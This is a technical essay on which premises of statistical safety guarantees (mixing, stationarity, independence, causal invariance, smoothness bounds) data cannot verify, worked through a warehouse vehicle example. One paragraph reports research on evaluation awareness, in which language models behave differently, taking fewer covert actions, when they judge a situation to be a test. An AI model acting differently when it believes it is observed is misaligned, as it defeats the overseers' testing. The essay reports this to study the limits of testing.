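Suppose the warehouse occasionally does a stocktake, during which temporary barriers block the vehicle's escape routes and one conflict in five ends in a collision. On average, a stocktake starts once every 300,000 steps and lasts 30,000 steps. A 100,000-step record that begins outside a stocktake has a probability of e^(−1/3), or 72%, of containing no stocktaking.

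Stocktaking takes up about 9% of the time, and a mission during it has an 18% chance of a collision. Averaged over all missions, the collision risk is at least 1.6%, twice the certified bound. Yet in 72% of cases the log would contain only normal operation, in which dependence fades within a few steps. The mixing time estimated from such a log would therefore be a few steps, while the true one is about 35,000. For questions about stocktaking, the log is about as informative as three independent observations.

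The formula for the required length gives the right answer here, but a developer who has never seen stocktaking cannot use it, because it depends on how often stocktaking starts. With two regimes, π is the share of time spent in the rarer one, and πγ is the rate at which it starts. Here 1/(πγ), the average wait for stocktaking to begin, is 300,000 steps. The record would need about 900,000 steps for a 95% chance of including at least one start, and a single period would give little information about how much such periods vary.

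The estimated mixing time also depends on which states the developer lists. If a listed state never occurs in the record, Hsu and colleagues set the basic estimate of γ to zero, which puts no upper limit on the mixing time. A developer whose record contains no stocktaking therefore gets a short estimated mixing time, with no warning, unless they listed stocktaking as a possible state.

### Testing a bound on the mixing coefficients

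Khaleghi and Lugosi assume only that the process is stationary and ergodic, which is much weaker than assuming a Markov chain. They test whether the sum of the α coefficients, ‖α‖, is at most a chosen number c, and they give a similar test for β. The analyst divides the observations into bins, looks at windows of several steps, and finds the largest dependence between events at the beginning and end of a window. The bins become finer and the windows longer as the record grows. Khaleghi and Lugosi prove that, with probability 1, the test gives the wrong answer only finitely many times.

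That is what "consistent" means here, and it guarantees nothing about any particular record. The test may still be wrong at 100,000 steps, and the theorem gives no bound on when the errors stop. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, proves that no better result is possible in general. When any hypothesis is tested against all other stationary ergodic processes, no record length makes both kinds of error unlikely for all processes at once. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes*, had already noted that how fast errors disappear must depend on the process.

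Khaleghi and Lugosi give an inequality for finite records, but it requires an enormous amount of data. For observations with two possible values, windows of four steps and ‖α‖ = 1, it requires about four billion windows to estimate the dependence at a lag of one step to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With five-step windows, it requires about 270 trillion. The inequality is crude, and far less data would probably be enough.

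A more serious problem is that the error bound is proportional to ‖α‖, which is unknown. Under the hypothesis that ‖α‖ is at most c, the analyst can substitute c for ‖α‖ and limit the chance of a false rejection. But if the hypothesis is false, ‖α‖ could be any number above c, so the inequality does not limit the chance of wrongly accepting fast mixing, which is the more dangerous error for a guarantee.

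### Ryabko's criterion

Ryabko's book states that mixing assumptions are "neither verifiable against a general alternative (such as stationarity)" nor easy to assess informally from data. This seems to contradict Khaleghi and Lugosi's test, but Ryabko's earlier paper, *A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes* (2009), shows why both can be right.

For observations with finitely many possible values, Ryabko characterizes the premises that have a test with two properties. The test falsely rejects with probability at most α at every record length, and for every stationary ergodic process that violates the premise, it fails to reject only finitely often. The condition involves the closure of the set of ergodic processes that satisfy the premise, which contains every process that is a limit of processes in the set, meaning that the probabilities of all finite patterns converge.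 Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, as if someone first drew an ergodic process at random and then ran it. The test exists exactly when every process in the closure is a mixture of ergodic processes that all satisfy the premise.

A slowly switching chain shows why mixtures matter. Suppose a warehouse is either quiet or busy, starts in either condition with equal probability, and switches with a tiny probability at each step. As that probability shrinks, the chain approaches an equal mixture of two constant processes, one always quiet and the other always busy. Now suppose one warehouse's log is entirely quiet and another's is entirely busy. The two warehouses could follow the same slow chain or two different constant processes. Ryabko uses this example to prove that, at levels below 1/4, no test of whether two such processes are the same can meet the requirements, even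 if both are known to be Markov chains.

The criterion separates several premises that sound alike:

- "The process has Markov order at most k" has a test. Ryabko also proves this for hidden Markov processes with at most k states.
- "The process mixes", with no stated speed, has no test. Finite-memory processes can imitate every stationary process, and a slight change makes any finite-memory process mix. The closure therefore includes processes that never mix, such as strict alternation between two values.
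- "The coefficients sum to at most c" has a test, because a process that such processes imitate arbitrarily well obeys the same limit.

Ryabko's remark applies to mixing at an unspecified speed, and Khaleghi and Lugosi test a specified limit.

A developer who wants to certify fast mixing needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the coefficients sum to more than c. This null hypothesis fails the criterion. Suppose a dangerous regime starts once in 100 million steps on average and lasts a million steps. It takes up about 1% of the time, so it could add one percentage point to the average mission risk, when the warehouse has room for an increase of only 0.2 points. If the regime is recognisable from a long stretch of data, the coefficients sum to nearly 10,000. But there is about a 99% chance that a 100,000-step record contains no data from the regime.

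Making such a regime rarer and longer brings the chance of missing it as close to 100% as one likes while the sum stays large. So a test that wrongly certifies slowly mixing processes at most 5% of the time also certifies a process with completely independent steps at most 5% of the time, however long the record is. Certifying a speed of mixing from data therefore requires further assumptions about the process, although data can refute a claimed speed.

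All these results assume stationarity, and tests of stationarity rely on mixing. The change-point test for reinforcement-learning data, for example, assumed a form of fading memory. Ryabko proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. If the data before and after a possible change come from arbitrary stationary ergodic processes, no consistent test can tell whether a change occurred, because a slow process can look like a change over the whole record.

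### Independence between two processes

Pooling the logs of two vehicles doubles the evidence only if the logs are independent of each other. Ryabko (2017) showed in *Independence clustering (without a matrix)* that no test for jointly stationary ergodic processes can both limit false alarms at every record length and eventually detect every dependence. He left open whether a test could meet the weaker requirement that the chance of error tends to zero for each pair of processes.

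Yao (2026) proves in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* that data cannot show that distant observations are nearly independent, even if every observation is 0 or 1. For any test whose power approaches 1 against every dependent pair, Yao constructs an independent pair for which the test wrongly rejects independence with a probability close to one half or higher at infinitely many record lengths.

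The construction uses rare markers. At every step, each process draws a hidden number, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. The number determines which hidden pattern on a list supplies that step's observation. Patterns far down the list are so rare that a short record almost never contains them.

At first, both processes use the same alternating pattern, 0101…, throughout the list. They are dependent, so at some record length the test almost always detects the dependence. Yao then gives each process its own pattern for the early part of the list. These two patterns are independent. Each alternates except for one irregularity per period, and the periods are so long that the record will probably contain no irregularity. The two patterns are in step about half the time, and then the record looks just like one from the dependent pair, so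 the test wrongly reports dependence.

The processes still share the pattern further down the list, so they are dependent, and the test must detect this at some greater length. Yao then replaces the next part of the list in the same way and repeats this indefinitely. In the limit the two processes share nothing and are independent, but the test gives the wrong answer at every chosen length.

Khaleghi and Lugosi's test with c = 0 is a consistent test of whether the steps of a single process are independent, as was an earlier test by Morvai and Weiss. The theorem does not apply to this case because a process with independent steps has no internal patterns, whereas two independent processes can each have long patterns that happen to coincide.

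Yao's pair is artificial and depends on the test it is meant to defeat. According to Yao, Ryabko obtained positive results for independent processes that are Markov or hidden Markov of a fixed order. But a developer can still run into a simple version of the problem. Suppose both vehicles' logs show one quiet month followed by one busy month. A shared delivery schedule could explain this, and so could two unrelated schedules that happened to coincide. The thousands of steps within each month don't help decide between these explanations, because each log contains only one change from quiet to busy.

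## Which premises can no data settle?

No amount of data can settle some premises, though a longer record or better logging can settle others. A premise may be false in more ways than any test can cover. It may also concern actions that nobody took, limit a quantity between or beyond the observed values, or describe the future.

### Too many alternatives

Suppose that conflicts in the warehouse follow a fixed timetable that nobody knows. The entry probability at each step is then either 0 or 1, far from a constant 0.01. Suppose also that whoever wrote the timetable marked each step as a conflict independently with probability 0.01. Averaged over all the timetables this could produce, the records have the same distribution as records from a constant probability of 0.01. A test that wrongly rejects the constant probability at most 5% of the time therefore rejects at most 5% of the timetables,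 weighted by how likely each was to be written. The rest pass every time, because a timetable always produces the same record.

Freedman (2009), in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives*, uses the same idea for continuous measurements. His simplest theorem is about a single number between 0 and 1. The premise is that all values are equally likely, and the alternative is that the number always takes one particular value, unknown to the statistician. If a test rejected with probability above α at every value, it would reject the premise with probability above α even when it is true. So a test with level α must reject with probability at most α at some value x, and its power against the alternative that the number is always x is therefore at most α.

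Another of Freedman's theorems concerns the premise that all measurements in a record are independent and follow the same uniform distribution. To construct an alternative, he picks a record for which the test accepts both it and almost all records very close to it. He then gives each measurement its own distribution, tightly concentrated around its value in that record. The measurements are still independent, but their distributions now differ greatly. They almost always produce a record very close to the chosen one, so the test almost always accepts it.

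If each measurement may have its own distribution, independence becomes untestable. Freedman proves that a test of independence with level α then has power at most α against every joint distribution with a density, however strong the dependence. Mixtures of independent distributions can approximate any such joint distribution, so a test that rarely rejects independent distributions must also rarely reject dependent ones with a density. Running many diagnostics does not help, because the developer combines them into one verdict, which makes them a single test.

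*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) gives a general criterion that also uses mixtures. It compares the set of all mixtures of distributions that satisfy the premise with the set of all mixtures of distributions in the alternative. Roughly, a test whose power exceeds its level against the entire alternative exists only if the distance between the two sets is positive. For the timetables the distance is zero, because a suitable mixture of them is the constant-probability process.

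If measurements are independent and identically distributed, standard tests eventually detect any fixed departure from a uniform distribution. Freedman recommends reporting diagnostics more often, because they can find gross errors, but being sceptical when a model passes. In *Limits of Econometrics*, he argues that nobody can infer the right model from data without "strong prior theory to limit the universe of possible models", and that such theory is rare in the social sciences. The warehouse is partly a better case, since physics limits how much braking can vary between runs. But the entry probability depends on what people do. Even if nobody believes in a secret timetable, a delivery schedule could produce something quite like one.

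A premise can also be untestable because it rules nothing out. Freedman's example is the proportional-hazards model, in which each subject's failure rate is a common baseline rate multiplied by a factor that depends on the subject's characteristics. If these characteristics may vary over time without restriction, the model fits any set of independent failure times with smooth distributions. The Markov property can also end up ruling nothing out. Li and colleagues suggest adding past measurements to the state until the property holds. If the developer adds the entire history, the property holds by definition. But then no state recurs within a log, so the developer cannot estimate transition probabilities by counting.

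### Tests that depend on each other

Practical tests get around Freedman's theorems by assuming some premises in order to test another. For a guarantee that needs all of them, this creates a circle:

| Method | Examines | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward test (Shi and colleagues) | Markov property | Constant transition probabilities, actions chosen from the current state, independent trajectories |
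| Change-point test (Li and colleagues) | Stationarity | Markov property, actions chosen from the current state, independent trajectories, fading memory |
| Histogram estimates of mixing | How fast dependence fades | Stationarity, and that dependence does fade |

Li and colleagues write that the Markov property is testable and refer readers to Shi and colleagues' test. That test treats the transition probabilities as constant, which is close to what Li and colleagues want to find out, so relying on it is circular. Shi and colleagues also assume strict stationarity, meaning that the distribution of the states does not change. They say this assumption only simplifies the presentation and that their test remains valid without it, but dropping it does not remove the circularity, because the hypothesis they test still includes constant transition probabilities.

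For example, suppose the vehicle's entry probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 halfway through 100,000 steps from clear, and the present state is always enough to predict the next one. Most conflicts then happen in the second half, and so do most of the steps that follow a conflict. About 130 of the 3,000 clear steps right after a conflict lead to another conflict, compared with 90 at a constant rate of 0.03. The order test's statistic is about 19, far above its cut-off of 3.84, so the developer rejects the Markov property and adds history to the state, although the actual problem is that the entry probability changed.

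The effects of two false premises can also cancel out. Suppose staff are more careful just after a conflict, which makes another conflict on the next clear step about 30% less likely. The 130 repeats then fall to about 90, and the order test has nothing to detect, even though neither the Markov property nor stationarity holds.

A rejection therefore shows that at least one premise in the package is false, but not which one. To interpret the rejection, the developer needs reasons from outside the record to trust some of the premises. Independence between trajectories is especially hard to establish, because both reinforcement-learning tests assume it, and Ryabko and Yao showed that no general test of it is reliable.

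### Actions nobody took

A guarantee for a new controller is a claim about what would happen if the vehicle acted differently. Such claims rest on a premise Freedman calls invariance to intervention, which means that relationships observed in existing data still hold when someone intervenes. He argues that testing this premise usually requires an experiment.

Suppose a supervisor can switch the vehicle to slow mode. The log contains 1,000 conflicts, 400 of them in slow mode. Of those 400, 80 ended in an emergency stop (20%), compared with 60 of the 600 in normal mode (10%). A model learned from this log would predict that slow mode doubles the rate of emergency stops. But perhaps the supervisor chooses slow mode when she sees a badly stacked pallet, which the log does not record. Slow mode would then be used in the more difficult conflicts, and it might make emergency stops less likely. Statisticians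 call the poor stacking an unmeasured confounder because it affects both the action and the outcome.

To predict the effect of always using slow mode, the developer needs to know what would have happened in slow mode in all 1,000 conflicts. The log records this for only 400 of them, 80 of which ended in an emergency stop. In slow mode, anywhere from none to all of the other 600 could have ended that way too, so the emergency-stop rate lies between 80/1,000 = 8% and 680/1,000 = 68%. Logging another million conflicts in the same way would not narrow this range.

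*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to digital twins, which are simulations that predict how a real process will respond to interventions. The paper calls a twin interventionally correct if the twin reproduces the distribution of real outcomes for every starting state and every sequence of actions. Without further assumptions, even an infinite log of observations does not determine the distribution of outcomes for a sequence of actions that people did not always take. Observational data alone therefore cannot certify that a twin is correct.

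The usual extra assumption is no unmeasured confounding, which means that whoever chose the actions used only recorded information and perhaps some unrelated randomness. A randomised trial guarantees this. Cornish and colleagues also prove that it holds when the recorded past and the action completely determine the next state, which may be a reasonable assumption in some low-level engineering problems. If the vehicle's software chose every action from the logged state, the developer knows that the premise holds. If a supervisor intervened, the developer could test whether her choices depended on earlier log entries, but not whether they depended on unrecorded information.

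### Refuting a digital twin

The range of 8% to 68% can refute a twin but cannot confirm one. A twin that predicts emergency stops in 5% of conflicts under constant slow mode is wrong whatever the supervisor saw, unless sampling error could explain the gap. The economist Charles Manski derived this kind of bound in 1990. Its width, as a share of the largest possible range, equals the proportion of cases in which someone took a different action, which is 60% here.

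This proportion gets close to 100% for long sequences of actions. With 25 possible treatments an hour, there are 390,625 possible sequences over four hours, and few patients will have received any particular one. Cornish and colleagues therefore derive bounds for subgroups that they define partly by readings taken during the treatment. The analyst follows each patient for as long as the actual treatment matches the sequence in question, and keeps the patient if all readings up to that point fit the subgroup. For patients who received the whole sequence, the analyst uses the real outcome. For the others, the analyst uses the lowest possible outcome to calculate the lower bound and the highest possible outcome to calculate the upper bound. The relative width is

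1 − Pr(patient received the whole sequence | readings fitted the subgroup for as long as the treatment matched).

If 90% of these patients received the whole sequence, the bounds cover only a tenth of the possible range. Cornish and colleagues prove that no narrower bounds are valid without further assumptions, because a process that reaches the limit exactly could have produced the same data. They also show that the subgroup generally has to be defined by ranges of readings. If it is defined by exact values of a continuous reading, the bounds can become as wide as the possible range.

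They used the method to test the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of human physiology, on intensive-care patients with sepsis. The data contained 11,677 patient trajectories from a Boston hospital, with hourly readings over four hours and 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They used 583 trajectories to choose what to test and the remaining 11,094 for the tests. They tested 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities, each hypothesis being that the simulator's average satisfies a lower or an upper bound, and kept the chance of any false rejection to 5%.

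They rejected at least one hypothesis for 10 of the 14 quantities. For four of these, the results compare with those from Manski's original bounds as follows:

| Quantity | Rejected with the new bounds | Rejected with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood chloride | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Blood sodium | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Blood potassium | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |

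The new bounds do much better for chloride and potassium, but Manski's bounds rejected a larger share of hypotheses for skin temperature. The errors also had consistent directions, which is useful for repairing the simulator. Pulse's averages were too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose.

For the four quantities without a rejection, the simulator may be accurate, or the bounds may be too wide to reveal its errors. A rejection does not show that the error is large enough to matter for treatment, because the tests do not include a tolerance.

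Cornish and colleagues also show why a direct comparison with real patients can mislead. In two examples involving blood bicarbonate, they compared the simulator's average with the average of patients who had received the same treatment. The two averages were closer in the example where the bounds refuted the simulator than in the one where they did not. A close match can be evidence against the simulator if doctors gave the treatment mainly to patients who differed from the others in some unrecorded way.

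The method removes the assumption about hidden causes but keeps two of the other premises of a guarantee: that patient trajectories are independent and that the process will not change between testing and use.

### Constants the developer has to supply

A conflict either ends in a collision or does not, so the average number of collisions per conflict must lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality relies on such limits. A developer who wants to bound the average cost of an accident has no obvious upper limit to use.

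Suppose 1,000 logged accidents cost £200 on average, and one accident in 100,000 starts a fire that costs £100 million. The fires add £1,000 to the true average, making it about six times the logged average. Yet a log of 1,000 accidents has a 99% chance of containing no fire. If fires are rarer and more expensive, the chance of missing them can be arbitrarily close to 100% and the true average arbitrarily high at the same time.

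Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage used this construction in 1956 to prove the result mentioned earlier with the t-test, that no test of an average has useful power if it must be valid for every distribution with finite variance. It also follows that a valid 99% upper confidence limit on the average would have to be infinite at least 99% of the time. Any finite limit therefore depends on an assumption about how large or variable the costs can be, and the data cannot confirm that assumption. To get a finite limit in the sepsis study, Cornish and colleagues cut off each quantity at the 20th and 80th percentiles of their pilot data, so their results concern averages of the cut-off values.

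Smoothness bounds have a similar problem, because a function can change sharply between observations. Suppose the developer measures the vehicle's stopping distance at every 0.1 m/s of speed, and neighbouring measurements differ by at most 0.2 metres. The data show that the Lipschitz constant is at least the steepest observed slope, but they give no upper limit. A software fault between 1.34 and 1.36 m/s could add two metres to the stopping distance at 1.35 m/s without affecting any of the measurements. The true constant would then be around 200 metres per m/s, though the steepest observed slope is at most 2. Measuring at more closely spaced speeds would find this fault, but could still miss a narrower one.

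Researchers disagree about how to handle this in safe Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning a machine while it operates. The algorithm tries one setting after another, but only settings that its model predicts to be safe. It estimates a safety function f, such as the distance the vehicle keeps from obstacles at each setting, and a common version of the theory gives the error bound

|f(x) − estimate at x| ≤ [B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))] × σ(x).

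Here σ(x) is the model's uncertainty at setting x, R is the noise level, γ measures how much the data can reveal about f, and δ is the allowed error probability. The developer has to supply B, an upper limit on the norm of f, which measures how sharply f varies.

Measurements cannot provide this upper limit. Let s be the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the measured points. Without noise,

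(norm of f)² = (norm of s)² + (norm of f − s)².

The data determine the first term on the right. The second term depends only on the values of f away from the measured points, and a spike in f between two of those points can make it arbitrarily large. The data can therefore show that B is too small, but they can't show that it is large enough.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call the norm bound a central obstacle to using these algorithms in practice. They point out that typical implementations replace the factor in square brackets with a convenient number, which invalidates the guarantee. They propose an algorithm that needs a Lipschitz constant instead of a norm bound. Tokmak and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, estimate the norm from data by comparing the unknown function with randomly generated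 ones. Their statistical guarantee depends on the real function resembling the random ones. Both proposals replace one untestable assumption with another. This can still be worthwhile, because an engineer may know how quickly a stopping distance can change with speed, but is unlikely to know the norm of a function in an abstract space.

### After the record ends

Two warehouses could behave identically until the last logged step and differently afterwards. Their records would have the same distribution, so every test would reject both equally often. No test can therefore detect a change that comes after the record ends, whereas a late change within the record is only difficult to detect. Freedman mentions the same limit in medical studies, where the data can't show what happens to patients after a study ends.

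Estimating how often the world changes also requires assuming a form of stationarity. If the warehouse changed its layout three times in the last five years, the developer could put the chance of a change next month at about 5%, but only by assuming that layout changes will continue at the same rate.

All forecasts have this problem, but it may be minor for worn brakes or falling pallets, because physical laws are the same in a trial as in regular use. People, however, adapt to the systems around them, as the medical interns may have adapted to their app's messages. Li and colleagues also cite the Covid-19 pandemic, when strict lockdowns were highly effective at first, but vaccination changed the case for them. In economics, Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that the relationships in a model may change when a government bases its policy on them.

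Like the human drivers in Dalrymple and colleagues' example, warehouse staff may take more risks once they are used to the vehicle. If the entry probability rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the mission bound rises from 0.8% to about 1.5%, above the warehouse's 1% limit. Data from a trial run while staff were still cautious would not show this increase.

AI systems can also behave differently in tests and in real use. Many recent language models can often tell the two apart, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this has become more common and makes testing before release less reliable. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that it affects behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated a situation as a test than when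 it did not. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests, but only 50 of them look like real use to it. If only those 50 show how it behaves in real use, the upper limit on its failure rate is 10% instead of 0.5%, as with the vehicle's last 50 conflicts. The developer usually does not know how many such tests there were. If there were none, the results may be no evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

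### Forecasters who know nothing

Even a model's record of successful predictions can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of a conflict every morning, and an inspector later compares the forecasts with what happened. A common test is calibration, which requires, for example, that conflicts occurred on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A forecaster who knows nothing about the warehouse can pass this test in the long run, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random in a way that depends on past results.

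Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that this applies to far more tests than calibration. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and passes the true model with probability at least 95%, whichever model is true, then some random way of choosing forecasts also passes that test with probability at least 95%, for every possible sequence of outcomes.

The proof treats the test as a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and an opponent, Nature, chooses the sequence of outcomes to make the forecaster fail. Suppose Nature must first announce the probability with which it will choose each sequence. The forecaster can then submit those probabilities as the forecast, which is now the true model and so passes with probability at least 95%. The minimax theorem of game theory shows that going first is no disadvantage in such a game if the players can randomise. The forecaster can therefore choose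 a random strategy in advance that also passes with probability at least 95%, whatever Nature chooses.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extend the result to many tests without a fixed end date, but also show that some tests cannot be passed without knowledge. When an inspector rejects forecasts using such a test, the rejection must depend on the forecaster's predictions for situations that have not yet occurred. A world model contains such predictions because it gives transition probabilities for every listed state and action, including those that never occur in the record. An inspector who examines the whole model therefore has more information than one who sees only daily forecasts.

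Even an honest developer, who would not choose forecasts at random to deceive an inspector, may keep adjusting a model until it passes a known set of tests. The model may then pass for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, and the theorem shows that a test cannot rule this out just by being fair to every possible true model.

Testing becomes possible again if the inspector restricts which models are admissible. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) consider processes whose future frequencies an expert can predict precisely after observing enough data. Their test requires the expert to announce in advance how much data will be enough, and then to make a precise prediction, which the inspector checks with an ordinary hypothesis test. An expert who knows the process knows how much data is needed, but an uninformed expert has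 to guess, and for every guessing strategy there is an admissible process on which the expert fails.

The restriction blocks Sandroni's proof because a mixture of admissible models is not always admissible, so the forecaster can no longer answer every strategy of Nature's by submitting the matching mixture. The inspector still has to justify the restriction. If the warehouse's conflict rate never settles, even an expert who knows exactly how the warehouse works may be unable to name a date, and the test could reject the true model.

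## Can premises be weakened or monitored instead?

When the record cannot confirm a premise, the developer can weaken it so that the guarantee still holds under some departures from the original. Alternatively, the developer can keep the premise and watch for signs of failure while the vehicle is in use. Either way, the guarantee then depends on a different premise, which is often easier to defend but still needs justification.

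### An allowance for drift and memory

The vehicle's guarantee already covers a credal set, which contains every entry probability up to 0.0151 and every probability of danger per conflict up to 0.0053. The developer can widen these ranges and let both probabilities vary at each step, depending on the time or on what happened before. The guarantee then no longer needs stationarity or the Markov property.

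The limits from the record remain valid, but they now apply to averages. Hoeffding's inequality still holds when each step has its own probability, and it then limits the average of those probabilities over the log. For the exact method, if the conflicts have dangers q₁, …, qₙ, the probability of a record with no collisions is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ). For a given average danger, this product is largest when all the dangers are equal, so 0.0053 is a valid limit on the average. Both arguments extend to probabilities that depend on the past.

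The developer still has to say how far a mission may differ from the log's average. If the allowance is 20% for each probability, the limits become 0.0182 and 0.0063, and the mission bound rises from 0.8% to 100 × 0.0182 × 0.0063, or 1.15%, which is more than the warehouse accepts. With an allowance of 10%, the bound is 0.97%.

Some of the earlier examples would need a far larger allowance. If the conflict rate is twice as high at night as by day, the night rate is a third above the average. If ten conflicts share an outcome, the first one carries all the danger, so it is ten times as dangerous as the average. The repeated conflicts with a 10% collision risk were 100 times as dangerous as the average conflict. Allowing for departures of any form also loosens the mission bound considerably, since a total variation distance of only 0.0001 per step adds a percentage point to it.

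*Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) points out that replacing changing probabilities with a constant range sometimes makes tight bounds very efficient to compute, though it loses precision. The guarantee still depends on an assumption about how wide that range should be.

### Conformal prediction without exchangeability

Some guarantees concern a single prediction instead of a mission. Suppose software predicts the vehicle's stopping distance, and the developer has logged its errors on 999 stops. Conformal prediction uses the 990th smallest error as the margin for the next stop. If the logged errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it falls within the margin with probability at least 99%. This holds however badly the model predicts, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of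 Conformal Prediction*, but a bad model produces a wide margin.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, work out what happens when the errors are not exchangeable. The analyst gives each logged error a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and takes the margin from the weighted errors. With a target error rate of α, they prove that

Pr(next error within margin) ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

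Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of errors and its distribution after swapping the i-th stop with the next one. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage. Setting all the weights to 1 gives a bound for ordinary conformal prediction.

If the stops are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of stop i and the next stop. If each stop further back adds at most ε to this distance and multiplies the weight by ρ, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If the distribution changed abruptly k stops ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.995, this bound is 0.7 percentage points for a change 1,000 stops ago, but 61 points for a change 100 stops ago.

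A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old data faster, but it leaves too little data for a low error rate. The margin is finite only if 1 − ρ is at most α, so the drift bound 2ε/(1 − ρ) cannot be lower than 2ε/α. At a target of 99%, keeping this bound below 0.2 percentage points requires ε to be below 0.00001 per stop. Barber and colleagues note that an additive loss like this matters most when the target error rate is very low, as it is in most safety guarantees.

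An analyst cannot determine the distances from the data, because each one involves a stop that has not happened yet. Barber and colleagues reply that the analyst usually needs only a rough idea of the departure, for instance that drift is gradual. That is enough to justify giving old data less weight, but a stated figure such as 98.8% requires a value for ε. They describe it as an important open question whether an analyst can tell from a particular data set that the loss is small.

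In practice the weights can help considerably. Barber and colleagues predicted how much electricity flowed between two Australian states at 3,444 time points over two and a half years, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the outcomes and fell well below the target for a long stretch in the middle, when the flow was noisier. With weights that shrank by 1% for each step back in time, coverage was 89.0%. Also using these weights to fit the prediction model gave 89.3% coverage and narrower intervals than the ordinary method. When the researchers shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, all three methods covered about 90%.

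One of their examples also shows that a premise can be rejected even when its failure does little harm. Suppose the probability of an outcome alternates between 0.505 and 0.495. Given a long enough record, a test of exchangeability can detect the alternation almost with certainty, yet coverage falls by at most two percentage points.

### A range or a changing probability

*On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman, 2022) shows that even an endless record may be unable to distinguish a definite probability that changes over time from a range of probabilities. The warehouse's record may therefore be unable to settle the objection that an allowance's range describes the warehouse badly because there is a definite conflict probability at every step.

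The comparison between the models uses a betting game. A gambler who cannot borrow bets on each step of an infinite sequence of conflicts and non-conflicts, and may only place bets with no expected profit according to the model. If the model gives a range of 1% to 2% for the probability of a conflict, a bet must have no expected profit at any probability in that range. The sequence is random for the model if no strategy that a computer can carry out makes the gambler arbitrarily rich.

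For every such range, Persiau and colleagues prove that some timetable has exactly the same random sequences. The timetable assigns each step one of the two end values, here 1% or 2%, and an irregular sequence, itself random in a similar sense, determines which. If a gambler's strategy obeyed the timetable but kept making bets that the range forbids, each of those bets would be profitable at one end value, so the timetable would have to have the other value at that step. A computer could then list infinitely many steps at which the timetable has, say, the value 2%, which is impossible because the sequence is irregular. The strategy must therefore obey the range as well after some point, and its earlier bets can have won only a limited amount.

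The timetable has to be uncomputable, meaning that no program can generate it. A regular timetable, such as 1% on odd steps and 2% on even steps, is more specific than the range, and a gambler can get rich on some sequences that fit the range but not the timetable. Conversely, an earlier theorem by two of the researchers shows that some sequences are random for a range but not for any computable model whose ranges are all narrower by some fixed amount.

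The range is the practical choice for the developer, because a program cannot learn an uncomputable timetable from a finite log. Persiau and colleagues consider learning a range much more feasible, though they call this part of their analysis preliminary. The developer must still assume that the ends of the range are right. The range from 0 to 1 is always right, since every sequence is random for it, but it gives no useful bound.

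### Betting against a premise

The same kind of bet can serve as a monitor. Suppose the developer wants an alarm if the vehicle's conflict rate rises from 1% to 2%. The monitor starts with a capital of 1. At every step from clear, it multiplies the capital by 0.02/0.01 = 2 if a conflict follows and by 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99 otherwise. If the rate is still 1%, the average factor is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. A test martingale is a non-negative capital process that starts at 1 and stays fair under the premise.

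In 1939, Jean Ville proved that the capital in such a game ever reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α. An alarm at 1,000 therefore has an error probability of at most 0.001, however long the monitor runs and however often anyone looks at it. If conflicts arrive exactly at the expected rate, the capital develops as follows:

| Steps from clear | Capital with 1% conflicts | Capital with 2% conflicts |
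|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.21 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.044 | 50 |
| 1,500 | 0.0093 | 350 |
| 1,800 | 0.0036 | 1,150 |

The detection delay follows from the average growth of the logarithm of the capital. At a rate of 2%, this is

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039 per step,

which is the information that each step provides about the change. The alarm requires ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so it takes about 6.9/0.0039 ≈ 1,800 steps, or 18 missions. The delay varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 1,000 steps. Accepting an error of 0.01 would shorten it only to about 1,200 steps, because the error enters through its logarithm. The size of the change matters much more. A rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 140,000 steps to detect, or 1,400 missions, even with a bet designed for it.

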